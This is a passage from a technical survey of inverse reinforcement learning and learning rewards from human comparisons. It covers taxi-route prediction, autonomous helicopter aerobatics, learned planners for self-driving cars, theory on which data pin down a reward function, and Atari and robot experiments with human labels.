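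Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS units recorded over 100,000 miles of driving in 12 weeks. The road map had more than 300,000 segments. They described each route with 22 features, which counted the miles on each type of road and the turns of each kind. They trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips, then used it to predict the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points.

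The predicted route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4 per cent for a model that always predicts the fastest route. The overlap was at least 90 per cent on 53 per cent of the trips, compared with 43 per cent for the fastest route. The best rival method of learning a reward came within about one percentage point on shared distance, so most of the gain over the fastest-route model came from learning drivers' preferences and only a little from the entropy rule.

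This tested prediction, using trips by the same drivers in the same city. The much larger Google Maps model also recommended routes, and Rawat and Rust report that it improved global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Route choice is a favourable application for inverse reinforcement learning, however, because the map is known, ordinary driving supplies the demonstrations, and a badly chosen weight only makes a trip slower.

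### Flying a helicopter

A helicopter's physics are uncertain, and a badly chosen reward weight can cause a crash. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (2007), Abbeel, Coates and colleagues used a 1.4-metre radio-controlled helicopter. It was the first to complete four manoeuvres under computer control: a forward flip and a sideways roll at low speed, and two kinds of "funnel". In a funnel, the helicopter flies sideways in a fast circle, pitched steeply, with its tail or nose pointing at the centre.

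The researchers first needed a model of how the helicopter responds to its controls. For the flips and rolls, they fitted the model to data from one to five minutes of flight in which a human pilot swept each of the four controls back and forth. The helicopter stayed upright throughout because its sensors were less accurate upside down. For the funnels, the researchers added data from the pilot flying funnels, and they twice improved the model with data from the computer's own attempts. They ruled out algorithms that learn the physics by seeking unfamiliar states, since these would crash the helicopter.

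The reward function had 24 features, which measured squared deviations from a target trajectory (the position, speed and orientation the helicopter should have at each moment), the build-up of such errors over time, the size of the control inputs and how abruptly these changed. The helicopter flies well only if the features are weighted correctly relative to one another. To find the weights, the researchers recorded a pilot's flight and ran Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm.

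The learned reward weights were "often unsafe to fly on the helicopter", so the researchers chose weights by hand. They raised or lowered the weights of the features on which the computer's flight differed most from the pilot's. For the flip, about an hour of tuning produced a controller that could flip indefinitely in the simulator. The real helicopter oscillated, which it never did when the pilot flew the flip, so they increased the penalty for abrupt control changes. They then reused the weights for the roll.

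In their conclusion, Abbeel and colleagues credit apprenticeship learning algorithms with determining the reward function. Ge likewise lists helicopter flight and simulated highway driving among the problems that such algorithms solved. The researchers used the inverse algorithm's general idea of adjusting the weights until the behaviour resembles the expert's.

They don't explain why the computed weights were unsafe, but the reason may be how the algorithm works. In each round, it chooses weights that expose differences from the expert, as when it penalised the right lane in the two-feature example. The guarantee applies to the finished collection of policies, so someone still has to find the good one. Trying out the candidates is safe on a simulated highway but dangerous with a real helicopter, and so is picking one at random before each flight.

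The hand-chosen weights worked very well for the funnels. In the tail-in funnel, the helicopter flew twelve circuits with a 5-metre radius at 5.3 metres per second, with a root-mean-square position error of 1.5 metres. Expert human pilots can keep up this accuracy for one or two circuits at most.

### Recovering what the pilot meant to fly

The flips and rolls were only at a novice's level. One cause was that the researchers had written the target trajectory by hand, and it is hard to write down a flip that a real helicopter can follow. They also tried many times to write a trajectory for the tic-toc, in which the helicopter points its tail towards the ground and swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum, but every attempt failed.

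In *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008) derived the trajectory from the pilot's flights instead. No single flight was good enough, because even an expert drifts and wobbles during aerobatics. Averaging several flights doesn't work either, because the pilot flies each one at a slightly different pace and the average may be a path no helicopter could follow.

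Their program treats every flight as an imperfect copy of one hidden trajectory that the pilot intended, with some stretches flown faster or slower. It alternates between aligning each flight in time with its current estimate of that trajectory and revising the estimate. The revision uses both the aligned flights and the physics model, so the result stays close to something the helicopter can fly. An extra term accounts for slow drift. The researchers could also add the kind of advice a novice pilot gets, such as to keep a flip in one place. Because the pilot's mistakes vary from flight to flight while the intention stays the same, the estimate can be better than any of the flights.

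The aligned flights also helped correct the model of the helicopter's dynamics. During violent manoeuvres, the general model's predictions of vertical acceleration were sometimes off by as much as three times gravitational acceleration. Once the program had matched corresponding moments across flights, it could correct the model separately for each part of the trajectory.

During in-place rolls, the spread in the helicopter's position fell from about 4.6 metres with the 2007 controller to 2.3 metres with the new one. The helicopter performed the tic-toc successfully on the first attempt. It also flew a complete airshow of more than ten manoeuvres in quick succession. Its position error in the airshow was 3.29 metres at first and 1.75 metres after the researchers refined the physics model with data from the helicopter's own flights. Coates and colleagues report that the computer outperformed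 the pilot's demonstrations in every case, and the pilot agreed.

*Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010) combined these pieces into a procedure that could teach the helicopter a new manoeuvre in less than an hour. The pilot flies for 20 minutes to provide data for a rough physics model, which is used for all manoeuvres. The pilot then demonstrates the new manoeuvre about ten times, and the researchers keep the five or so best flights. Finally, they choose a reward function that penalises departures from the inferred trajectory. They found that "a fairly wide range of reward functions" worked, probably because the trajectory was so close to one the helicopter could fly. This had often not been true of hand-written trajectories. A good target trajectory thus made the exact reward weights, which inverse reinforcement learning was supposed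 to find, much less important.

The same study includes 25 landings with the engine off, all gentle and without damage. In this emergency manoeuvre, the helicopter glides down while the air keeps its rotor turning, then uses the energy stored in the rotor to slow down just above the ground. The target for the slowing phase was the pilot's best demonstration, adjusted so that the helicopter ended with no forward speed.

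The helicopter also flew one manoeuvre that the pilot hadn't demonstrated. In "chaos", often considered the hardest manoeuvre of all, the helicopter flips repeatedly while spinning rapidly about its vertical axis. The researchers started from demonstrations of ordinary flips, redesigned the controller to ignore which way the nose pointed, and added a spin of 320 degrees per second. This step beyond the demonstrations came from the engineers' understanding of the manoeuvre, not from a learned reward.

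### What the pilot supplied

| Ingredient | Flips, rolls and funnels (2007) | Later aerobatics (2008 to 2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Physics data | Five minutes of control sweeps, plus funnel flights for the funnels | 20 minutes of general flying, refined with the demonstrations |
| Target trajectory | None: the researchers wrote it by hand | About five good flights of each manoeuvre or airshow |
| Trade-offs in the reward | A reference flight that guided the researchers' choice of weights | Little: many choices of weights worked |

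Only the trade-offs resemble what comparisons supply. A person who watches two flips can easily prefer the one without oscillation. Nearly the same judgement led the researchers to raise the penalty for abrupt control changes, but they were comparing the computer's flying with the pilot's rather than with another of the computer's attempts.

The target trajectory is a less clear-cut case than the physics data because the reward function measures distance from it, making it part of the goal. In principle, people could steer a learner towards a good tic-toc by comparing its attempts. Hopper learned its backflip without a target trajectory, though only in a simulator. A helicopter team without a pilot would first need an accurate simulator, but the pilot's flights had made the simulator accurate.

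The helicopter results are therefore strong evidence that expert flights are valuable, but only weak evidence that inverse reinforcement learning is a good way to find reward weights. It would also be unfair to judge pairwise comparisons against these results, because comparisons could at best have replaced the pilot's role in finding the reward weights, which was the part of the pilot's contribution that mattered least in the end.

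### Learned rewards on public roads

Engineers who put learned rewards into real cars have faced the same safety problem, and they usually handle it by restricting what the reward can decide. Many planners work in two stages, with one component proposing several trajectories for the car and another scoring them (*FLoRA*, Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan, 2025). Hand-written scoring rules are easy to read but hard to get right, which is one reason to learn the scores from human drivers.

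Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022) at the self-driving car company Motional built DriveIRL, the first learned planner to drive a car in dense city traffic using inverse reinforcement learning. They trained its scoring model on more than 500 hours of expert driving in Las Vegas. A simple safety filter removes dangerous trajectories before the model scores the rest.

Its successor learned from 1,360 hours. Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TreeIRL*, describe the training as a series of multiple-choice questions. For each recorded situation, the program generates a set of candidate trajectories and marks the one closest to what the human driver did next as the right answer. The scoring network gives each candidate a number z, and the probability of the right answer is

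P = exp(z*) / Σ exp(zᵢ)

where z* is the right answer's score and the sum covers all the candidates. This is the maximum-entropy formula with a shortlist in place of every possible path. With only two candidates on the list it would be a comparison, answered by what the driver did.

The definition of "closest" still includes some trade-offs chosen by hand. Tomov and colleagues weight differences in speed five times as heavily as differences in position, and the near future more heavily than later moments. They do this partly because a driver may react to something the program couldn't have predicted, such as a traffic light turning green.

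The quality of the candidate trajectories matters as much as the scores. DriveIRL generated candidates by a fixed procedure. Most of them braked or accelerated too much, and sometimes none was suitable. *TreeIRL* instead uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences of actions and concentrates on the promising ones. The search mainly handles safety and progress, and the learned score mainly handles comfort. An error in the learned reward can do limited harm because the score only picks among trajectories that have already passed other checks, whereas a policy trained freely on the same reward could learn to exploit the error.

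The researchers tested the planner in large simulations and on more than 500 miles of public roads around Las Vegas. It achieved the best balance of safety, progress, comfort and resemblance to human driving among the planners they compared. DriveIRL had also driven comfortably, but the safety driver had to take over several times. The newer test is impressive for a learned reward, but it covered only lane-following and keeping a distance from other traffic, and 500 miles is far too few to show how often a car would crash.

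More recordings may not solve the safety problem, because good drivers rarely get into dangerous situations. Comparisons may help here, since people can judge two simulated near-misses that no expert would agree to demonstrate.

Another self-driving company, Aurora, uses the same two-stage design, which it calls "Proposer-Ranker". Aurora's *AI Alignment* presents the design as the company's way of making the vehicle safe and human-like. The design works with any source of rankings, including written rules and comparisons, so its spread is little evidence of how well inverse reinforcement learning works. Not all strong planners imitate people. Tomov and colleagues point to Gigaflow, which learned to drive in simulated traffic made up of copies of itself and surpassed the state of the art on several benchmarks.

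In other driving research, demonstrations often replace tedious manual tuning. Rosbach, in a doctoral thesis, uses maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to set the reward of a planner that experts would normally tune by hand. The planner samples a large and varied set of manoeuvres, which keeps the method's sum over alternatives manageable. *DRIVE* (2025) takes soft constraints, which a planner can violate for a penalty, from expert demonstrations and passes them to an optimisation program. Other researchers fit a separate reward to each driver, according to *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025), although passengers may not want a car that drives as they do.

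Neural networks have largely replaced short lists of features. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes an early deep-learning version in which a network learns to assign lower cost to expert trajectories than to others, and the program alternates between training this network and the policy. Designers no longer need to name every relevant quantity in advance, but imperfect experts remain a central concern.

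Imperfect demonstrations are less of a problem when the aim is to simulate traffic for testing self-driving cars, because the simulated drivers should make the same mistakes as the real drivers a self-driving car will have to cope with. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) covers methods that train a policy against a second network, which is trained to distinguish the policy's driving from real people's. One such method also extracts a reward function that still works when the vehicle's dynamics change.

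## What each kind of data can determine in principle

The helicopter flights can't show how much the pilot's data revealed about the goal, because the physics model and the engineers also contributed. Theorists isolate that question by assuming unlimited data and training that always finds the best policy. If several reward functions still fit the data under these assumptions, more data of the same kind can't distinguish between them.

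### Which differences matter

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) grouped together all the reward functions that would produce identical data. With unlimited data, a learner can find the right group but can't tell which reward function in it is correct. They then considered whether this ambiguity matters for the learned reward's intended use. It is harmless if every reward function in the group leads to the same result in that use.

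In symbols, f(R) is the data that a reward function R would produce, and g(R) is whatever someone wants to compute from R, such as the best policy. The data are sufficient if, for all reward functions R₁ and R₂,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

The same ambiguity can be harmless in one use and harmful in another. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who likes state A best, then B, then C, and a machine that has learned the order A, C, B. The machine correctly goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, which the user likes least.

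### Two changes that leave the best policy alone

Ng, Harada and Russell described the best-known harmless change to a reward function, potential shaping, in 1999. It uses a potential Φ, which can be any function that assigns a number to each state, as long as states that end an attempt get 0. The new reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a robot has to get from a start state through a middle state to a goal, where the attempt ends. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, everything else gives 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Let the potential be 2 at the start, 5 in the middle and 0 at the goal.

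| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start to middle | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 |
| Middle to goal | 10 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = 5 |
| Waiting at the start | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2 |

Going straight to the goal earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the original reward and 2.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 7 under the shaped one. Waiting for one step first earns 8.1 and 6.1. Shaping lowers the total by 2 in both cases, which is the potential of the starting state, because the later potentials cancel. Since shaping lowers the total by the same amount for every attempt from the same start, it never changes which policy is best, whatever the environment.

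Skalse and colleagues describe another change, S′-redistribution, which applies when an action has an uncertain outcome. Suppose a robot crossing a frozen pond has a 0.8 probability of reaching the far bank, for a reward of 5, and a 0.2 probability of falling through the ice, for a reward of −10. Crossing has an average reward of 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2. A reward function that gives 2.5 for the far bank and 0 for the fall also averages 2. The robot has to decide before it knows the outcome, so both reward functions lead to the same decisions as long as the probabilities stay the same.

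### What demonstrations leave open

Skalse and colleagues proved how much ambiguity about the reward function remains for many kinds of data. The results below assume unlimited data from a single environment and people who behave exactly as the relevant formula describes.

| Data | What remains open | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations by a perfect expert | How bad the other actions are, and most rewards in states the expert never visits | Yes |
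| Demonstrations by a noisily rational expert | Potential shaping, redistribution, and rewards for steps that no attempt can reach | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of clips | Only rewards for steps that can't happen | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole attempts | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and rewards for steps that no attempt can reach | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of clips | At least the scale of the rewards, and in some environments much more | Not always |

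A perfect expert reveals which actions are best, but not by how much. Formally, a reward function R₂ fits the expert's policy if some function Ψ satisfies

E[ R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly for the actions that the expert takes. Ψ(s) is then the best expected total from state s under R₂. The inequality sets no limit on how bad the other actions are, so a mistake that costs 1 looks the same as a mistake that costs 1,000 if the expert makes neither. The all-zero reward function, which fits any behaviour in Ng and Russell's original problem, usually drops out here. This is because Skalse and colleagues assume that the expert takes every optimal action at least occasionally, and under an all-zero reward every action is optimal.

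An expert who makes mistakes can reveal more, because the frequency of each mistake shows how much worse it is than the best action. A noisily rational expert takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(βA), where A is zero for the best action and negative for the others, and a higher β means fewer mistakes. When β is 1, an action with A = −1 occurs 37 per cent as often as the best action, and one with A = −3 occurs only 5 per cent as often.

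Even so, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that no amount of data from such an expert can, alone, remove the ambiguity from potential shaping. But if the designer knows that the reward depends only on the state, and the environment's dynamics meet a certain condition, the demonstrations determine the reward up to an added constant.

Real experts may also still be learning. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, using two models of the expert. One assumes only that the expert's average loss per step shrinks towards zero over time. An observer can then find good actions just by assuming that the expert's latest action is the best one. With a single state, the observer's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most a fixed amount. But the researchers proved that no method can reliably recover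 the reward values from such an expert.

In their other model, the expert gradually becomes noisily rational. Counting how often the expert takes each action then recovers the reward values up to an added constant, which the researchers assume is known. Here too, the expert's persistent mistakes reveal the size of the rewards.

### What comparisons leave open

For noisy comparisons, Skalse and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry formula, with each clip's total discounted reward multiplied by the same parameter β. In principle, comparisons of this kind leave less ambiguity than any demonstrations. Suppose a person compares two one-step clips of the robot on its way to the goal, one of it waiting and one of it moving to the middle. Under the original reward, both clips are worth 0, so the person picks each one half of the time. Under the shaped reward, they are worth −0.2 and 2.5, so with β at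 1 the person picks the move about 94 per cent of the time. Clip comparisons can therefore distinguish two reward functions that lead to the same best policy.

Comparisons of whole attempts can't distinguish the two reward functions. Going straight to the goal scores 0.9 higher than waiting first under both, so the person picks it 71 per cent of the time either way. This doesn't matter if the aim is only to train a policy.

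The result for clips is strong partly because it covers comparisons between clips of any length, even between a single step and a clip with no steps. If people preferred the single step 73.1 per cent of the time, its reward would have to be 1.0. Nobody runs such comparisons in practice, and Skalse and colleagues left the effect of limits on clip length to future work.

### Identical answers, different best actions

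Restricting the questions or removing the noise greatly affects what comparisons can determine. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) examined comparisons between clips of equal length. They call a choice model identifiable if unlimited answers generated by it, covering every possible pair of clips, always determine the set of best policies. They constructed cases in which answers from the standard model, which is based on partial return, do not determine that set.

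Even if a person always prefers the clip with the higher total reward, their comparisons may not determine the best action, however many are collected. Suppose a machine can play safe and earn 0, or take a gamble that loses 10 half the time. The other half, the gamble wins 11 under one reward function and 9 under another. It is worth 0.5 on average under the first, so the machine should gamble, but −0.5 under the second, so it should play safe. Under both functions, the person ranks winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing, so their answers are the same.

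Errors would help here, because people make fewer of them when the gap is larger. With β at 0.1, a person would choose a win of 11 over the safe outcome 75.0 per cent of the time, and a win of 9 only 71.1 per cent of the time. Enough answers would reveal the difference. But with β at 1, the person would choose wrongly about once in 60,000 answers for a win of 11 and once in 8,000 for a win of 9, so any realistic set of answers would look noiseless.

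The errors must also follow the assumed formula. Suppose people pick the better outcome 90 per cent of the time, no matter how large the gap is. With β at 1, the formula converts 90 per cent into a gap of 2.2. The program would estimate that the win is exactly as far above zero as the loss is below it, and so rate gambling and playing safe as equally good, whether the true win is 11 or 9. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage of noisy comparisons depends heavily on the precise structure of the noise and won't hold for many other kinds of error.

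Noiseless comparisons can also fail without any gambling. Suppose a shortcut reaches the exit in one step with a reward of −10, while a detour takes two steps. The detour is better if each of its steps has a reward of −4, but worse if each has a reward of −6. Comparisons of one-step clips can't distinguish these cases, because a detour step has a higher reward than the shortcut in both. Longer clips would solve this example, but Knox and colleagues showed how to construct a similar one for any fixed clip length.

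Noise makes no difference to another of their cases, in which a constant is added to the reward for every step. Comparisons of equally long clips can't detect this change. Suppose that each step gives a reward of −1 until the machine reaches a goal, so the best policy is to get there as quickly as possible. If 2 is added to every step's reward, each step away from the goal gives a reward of 1, and the best policy is never to arrive. These comparisons therefore can't determine whether the task is to reach the goal or avoid it.

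Knox and colleagues suspect that this problem partly explains why researchers so often force all attempts to last equally long. Comparing clips of different lengths would also solve it in principle. With a reward of −1 per step, the formula gives a one-step clip a 73 per cent chance of beating a two-step clip, and with +1 per step the two-step clip has the same chance of winning. This is why the theorem about noisy clips and the counterexample can both be correct. However, comparing clips of different lengths works only if people judge a longer clip by adding up its rewards, which is a strong assumption.

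One-step clips also carry no information about the discount factor. The program has to get it from another source, and a wrong value can change the best policy. Knox and colleagues proved that an alternative choice model, based on a clip's regret (how far its actions fall short of the best possible decisions), avoids all of these failures.

### Using a learned reward in a new environment

In the frozen pond example, no demonstration on the thicker ice could distinguish the true reward function from one that gives 2.5 for the far bank and 0 for a fall. This ambiguity is harmless there, but it can become dangerous if the ice thins and the chance of falling through rises from 0.2 to 0.5. Under the true reward, crossing is then worth 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 10 = −2.5, so the robot should stay where it is and earn 0. Under the other reward function, crossing is still worth 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25, so the robot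 would cross.

The error has no upper limit. Let x be the reward for reaching the bank, y the reward for falling, and L any number at all. The equations

0.8x + 0.2y = 2

0.5x + 0.5y = L

always have a solution. The first equation ensures that the reward function fits all the demonstrations on thick ice, and the second sets the value of crossing on thin ice to L. Skalse and colleagues proved the general version. If the data can't detect redistribution, the learned reward can give any value whatsoever to every action whose outcome probabilities differ between the two environments, even if they differ only slightly.

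The theorem covers demonstrations by perfect and by noisily rational experts, because both choose according to the average outcome. Its result weakens the case for learning rewards because they transfer, at least when they are learned from demonstrations in a single environment. Combining demonstrations from several environments can reduce the ambiguity. The theorem assumes that the reward depends on how a step turns out. If it depends only on the state and the action, redistribution can't occur.

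The theorem doesn't apply to noisy comparisons of clips, since a person who watches the robot fall through the ice judges the fall itself. But these comparisons don't determine the reward for anything that can't happen in the training environment, such as moving through a spot where a wall stands. That reward would matter if someone later removed the wall.

Gleave and colleagues trained policies to move a simulated point around a wall to a goal. They then moved the wall to test the learned rewards in a changed maze. The comparisons and demonstrations were all synthetic, not collected from people. Policies trained on a reward learned from comparisons scored −5.6 in the original maze and −5.0 in the changed one. Policies trained on the true reward scored −5.2 and −6.6. The researchers also learned rewards from demonstrations with two versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which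 trains a reward function and a policy against each other. New policies trained on those rewards scored between −23 and −31.

This result favors comparisons, but it doesn't test the transfer theorem, because the rewards learned from demonstrations had already failed in the original maze. The policies trained alongside those rewards did well there, and Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable only along the paths those policies took. The experiment also used a single maze and error-free synthetic answers, so it can't show how well human comparisons would work.

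### How many comparisons are enough

With finite data, even an identifiable reward function comes with some error. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, calculated how fast it shrinks. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features and that people follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Let θ* be the true weights and θ̂ the weights that best fit n comparisons. With probability 1 − δ,

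‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ C √( (d + log(1/δ)) / n )

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many comparisons, and doubling the number of features takes roughly twice as many. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (2025) uses a similar rate for tasks with several goals, with on the order of d log(1/δ)/ε² comparisons needed to find the direction of the trade-off between d goals to within an angle ε.

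The factor C depends strongly on the size of the rewards. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the bound for single actions includes a factor of about 5. If they lie between −5 and 5, the factor is about 150, and the same guarantee takes almost 900 times as many comparisons. This is because nearly everyone picks an option that is much better than the other, so the answers give little information about how much better it is. The gamble with β at 1 was so hard to resolve for the same reason.

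Far fewer comparisons would be enough if each one revealed the exact strength of the preference. For a reward that is a weighted sum of p features, *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that p + 1 well-chosen trajectories can suffice in the best case, because they provide p differences from which to solve for the p unknown weights. If the reward is not assumed to be a weighted sum, the guarantee covers only the trajectories in the data.

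Zhu and colleagues also derived the first bound of this kind for maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. It has an extra factor, the number of possible trajectories from a starting state, which can be very large. But the bound is only an upper limit on the error, and the researchers point to a way of improving it, so the extra factor doesn't show that a demonstration is less informative than a comparison.

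### Small error, large shortfall

The symbol Σ in the bound means that each error in θ̂ is weighted by how much the compared options differed in the features concerned. If two features always appeared together in the comparisons, or if a feature never varied, the corresponding error has zero weight.

As a result, a learned reward can converge by this measure and still produce a bad policy. Zhu and colleagues constructed a four-action problem in which this happens. If the machine picks the action with the highest learned reward, its expected performance shortfall is at least 0.1, however many comparisons people answer. They confirmed the pattern in simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons.

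The danger comes from options that people rarely compare. Suppose one action appears in only one of 10,000 comparisons and the program overestimates its reward by 1. The mistake adds only about √(1/10,000) = 0.01 to the measured error and hardly affects predictions about similar comparisons. But if the mistake makes this action look best, the policy will choose it every time.

Zhu and colleagues use pessimism, which subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the estimated value of each policy, so that one lucky comparison no longer makes an action look attractive. The shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n if the comparisons cover the features of the best policy's behaviour well. They also proved that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. With neural networks, pessimism can only be approximated, for example by penalising policies for departing from the behaviour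 in the data.

Pessimism suits a fixed collection of recordings better than a robot that starts with random movements, because it discourages all behaviour that nobody has compared yet, including everything good that the robot hasn't discovered. Christiano and colleagues addressed the same problem by asking for new comparisons while the policy trained, so that the data also covered the new behaviour the policy produced.

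### Measuring the distance between reward functions

Researchers usually check a learned reward by training a policy on it and watching the result. This is slow, a bad result may come from the training algorithm rather than the reward, and a good result applies only to the environment used in the test. Gleave and colleagues therefore proposed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which compares two reward functions directly.

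EPIC first removes any potential shaping by replacing each reward function R with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

Here S, S′ and A are states and an action drawn at random. If someone has shaped R with a potential, the potential's effects on the terms cancel. The program then samples many steps, calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions over these steps, and converts it into a distance:

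D = √( (1 − ρ) / 2 )

The EPIC distance between two reward functions is 0 if they differ only in shaping and scale, 0.71 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are opposites. In one example, two reward functions on a small grid with a cliff had the same best policy when every move succeeded, so watching the trained policies would have suggested that the reward functions were equivalent. Their EPIC distance was 0.27, and their best policies differed once the robot could slip.

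A small distance guarantees a small performance shortfall. If a machine follows the best policy for the learned reward, its shortfall is at most

16K ‖R‖₂ D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖₂ is the size of the true reward and K reflects how well the sampled steps cover those that the best policies take. The guarantee matters more as a principle than as a number. With γ at 0.99, the distance is multiplied by 1,600 even before K and the size of the reward come in.

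Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, objected that this bound measures the shortfall against the size of the rewards instead of the gap between the best and worst policies. A reward function may contain large numbers even though the best and worst policies earn almost the same total, so a shortfall that is small relative to those numbers could be nearly the whole gap. They also found that EPIC can assign a positive distance to reward functions that rank all policies identically. Their family of distances removes redistribution as well as shaping, and it bounds the worst-case shortfall, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, from both above and below.

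In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, a standard version of the new distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual shortfall, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. However, the new distances depend on the dynamics of one environment, while EPIC is meant to hold across many. Both require the true reward or a good substitute for it, so neither can be used directly to certify a reward function learned for a task such as the backflip.

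### Wrong models and missing data

All of these guarantees depend on the choice model being right. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge in their study of data sources that real demonstrators are rarely perfect or noisily rational in the way the formula requires, so learning algorithms often rest on false assumptions. More data can't correct this error, because the program's estimate would converge more tightly on the wrong reward function.

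Even a small relaxation of the model can bring back ambiguity. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) considers several raters whose reliability is unknown. If α is a rater's reliability and ΔR is the difference in reward between two clips, the probability of each answer depends only on the product αΔR. Doubling every reward and halving every α leaves these probabilities unchanged, which is harmless. But if some raters may answer perversely, so that α can be negative, reversing the sign of every reward and every α also leaves them unchanged. Resolving this ambiguity requires grounds from outside the data for assuming that at least one rater has a positive α.

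*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) relaxes the model in another way, by letting each item's appeal vary from one judgement to the next, with an average and a spread that differ between items. Comparisons alone can't determine both, because multiplying all the averages and spreads by the same number leaves the probability of every choice unchanged. The paper proposes collecting absolute judgements against two fixed standards. If an item clears a standard set at 0 about 84 per cent of the time and one set at 1 half of the time, its average and spread must both be 1. Judging items against a standard is less simple than asking which of two is better.

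Richer answers can also make the reward function harder to fit. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) studies comparisons with four possible answers instead of two. The loss is then unavoidably non-convex, so fitting can stop at a solution that is better than those near it but not the best overall. The paper's guarantees also require conditions on which comparisons people receive, much as those of Zhu and colleagues require coverage.

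Even a direct comparison with the true reward can miss a flaw in a reward function if the data have poor coverage. Gleave and colleagues showed this in the maze with a reward function they named Mirage, which matches the true reward everywhere except near one distant spot, where it gives more reward than at the real goal. When they sampled steps from an expert, who never went near the spot, the EPIC distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.00005. With random movements it was 0.017, lower than the distance for the reward learned from comparisons. The flaw showed up only when they mixed expert and random behaviour, which got round the wall and then wandered, and the distance rose to 0.397. Policies trained on Mirage scored −30 in the original maze, compared with −5 for policies trained on the true reward.

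## Simulator experiments in which the true reward is known

Gleave and colleagues designed Mirage to look right but train a bad policy. A reward function fitted to comparisons can have the same kind of flaw by accident, and simulators make such flaws easy to detect. The experimenter takes a task that already has a reward function, such as an Atari game with a score, and hides that function from the learner. The learner fits its own reward function to comparisons and trains a policy on it. The experimenter then runs the policy and adds up the true reward it receives.

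Two further runs show where any loss in performance comes from. In one, the same training algorithm receives the true reward directly, and its score serves as the target. In the other, the learner receives synthetic labels from a program that always picks the clip with the higher total true reward. If the second run scores lower than the first, the difference comes from learning the goal through comparisons. If human labels lead to a lower score than synthetic ones, the additional difference comes from the human labelers.

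The design works only for tasks that already have a good reward function, which are the ones that need comparisons least.

### Eight robots and seven Atari games

Christiano and colleagues used eight simulated robot tasks. Besides Hopper, the tasks included a four-legged robot called Ant and an arm called Reacher, which has to bring its fingertip to a target. The true rewards were simple formulas of distances, positions and speeds. People answered 700 comparisons per task, and the program answered 350, 700 or 1,400.

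With 700 labels, the policies nearly matched those trained on the true reward in all eight tasks, although training was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic labels, they did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward function assigns reward to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward, which makes it easier to learn from.

Depending on the task, a human answer was between half as useful and just as useful as a synthetic one, except on Ant, where human answers did clearly better. The instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this guidance helped. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it worked less well, so the better result on Ant was partly due to the instructions.

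The Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons per game.

| Game | Policies trained on comparisons, compared with policies trained on the true reward |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Matched them or came close with 3,300 synthetic labels |
| Seaquest, Qbert | Came close with synthetic labels, but learned more slowly |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Improved substantially but never matched them with synthetic labels |
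| Enduro | Learned with difficulty from synthetic labels, but did better with human labels |

In most games, human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40 per cent fewer synthetic labels. The researchers list three possible reasons for the shortfall: mistakes, disagreements between contractors working on the same run, and an uneven pace of work that bunched the labels around a few stages of training.

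In Qbert, the player hops around a pyramid and changes the colour of its blocks. The policy trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of this game are confusing. Human labels worked better in Enduro, where a driver scores by passing other cars. Random driving rarely passes any, so an untrained policy can learn almost nothing from the score, but people rewarded any progress towards passing a car. The resulting policy beat the one that the same type of algorithm learned from the score, though another standard algorithm, DQN, does about as well as the human-trained policy.

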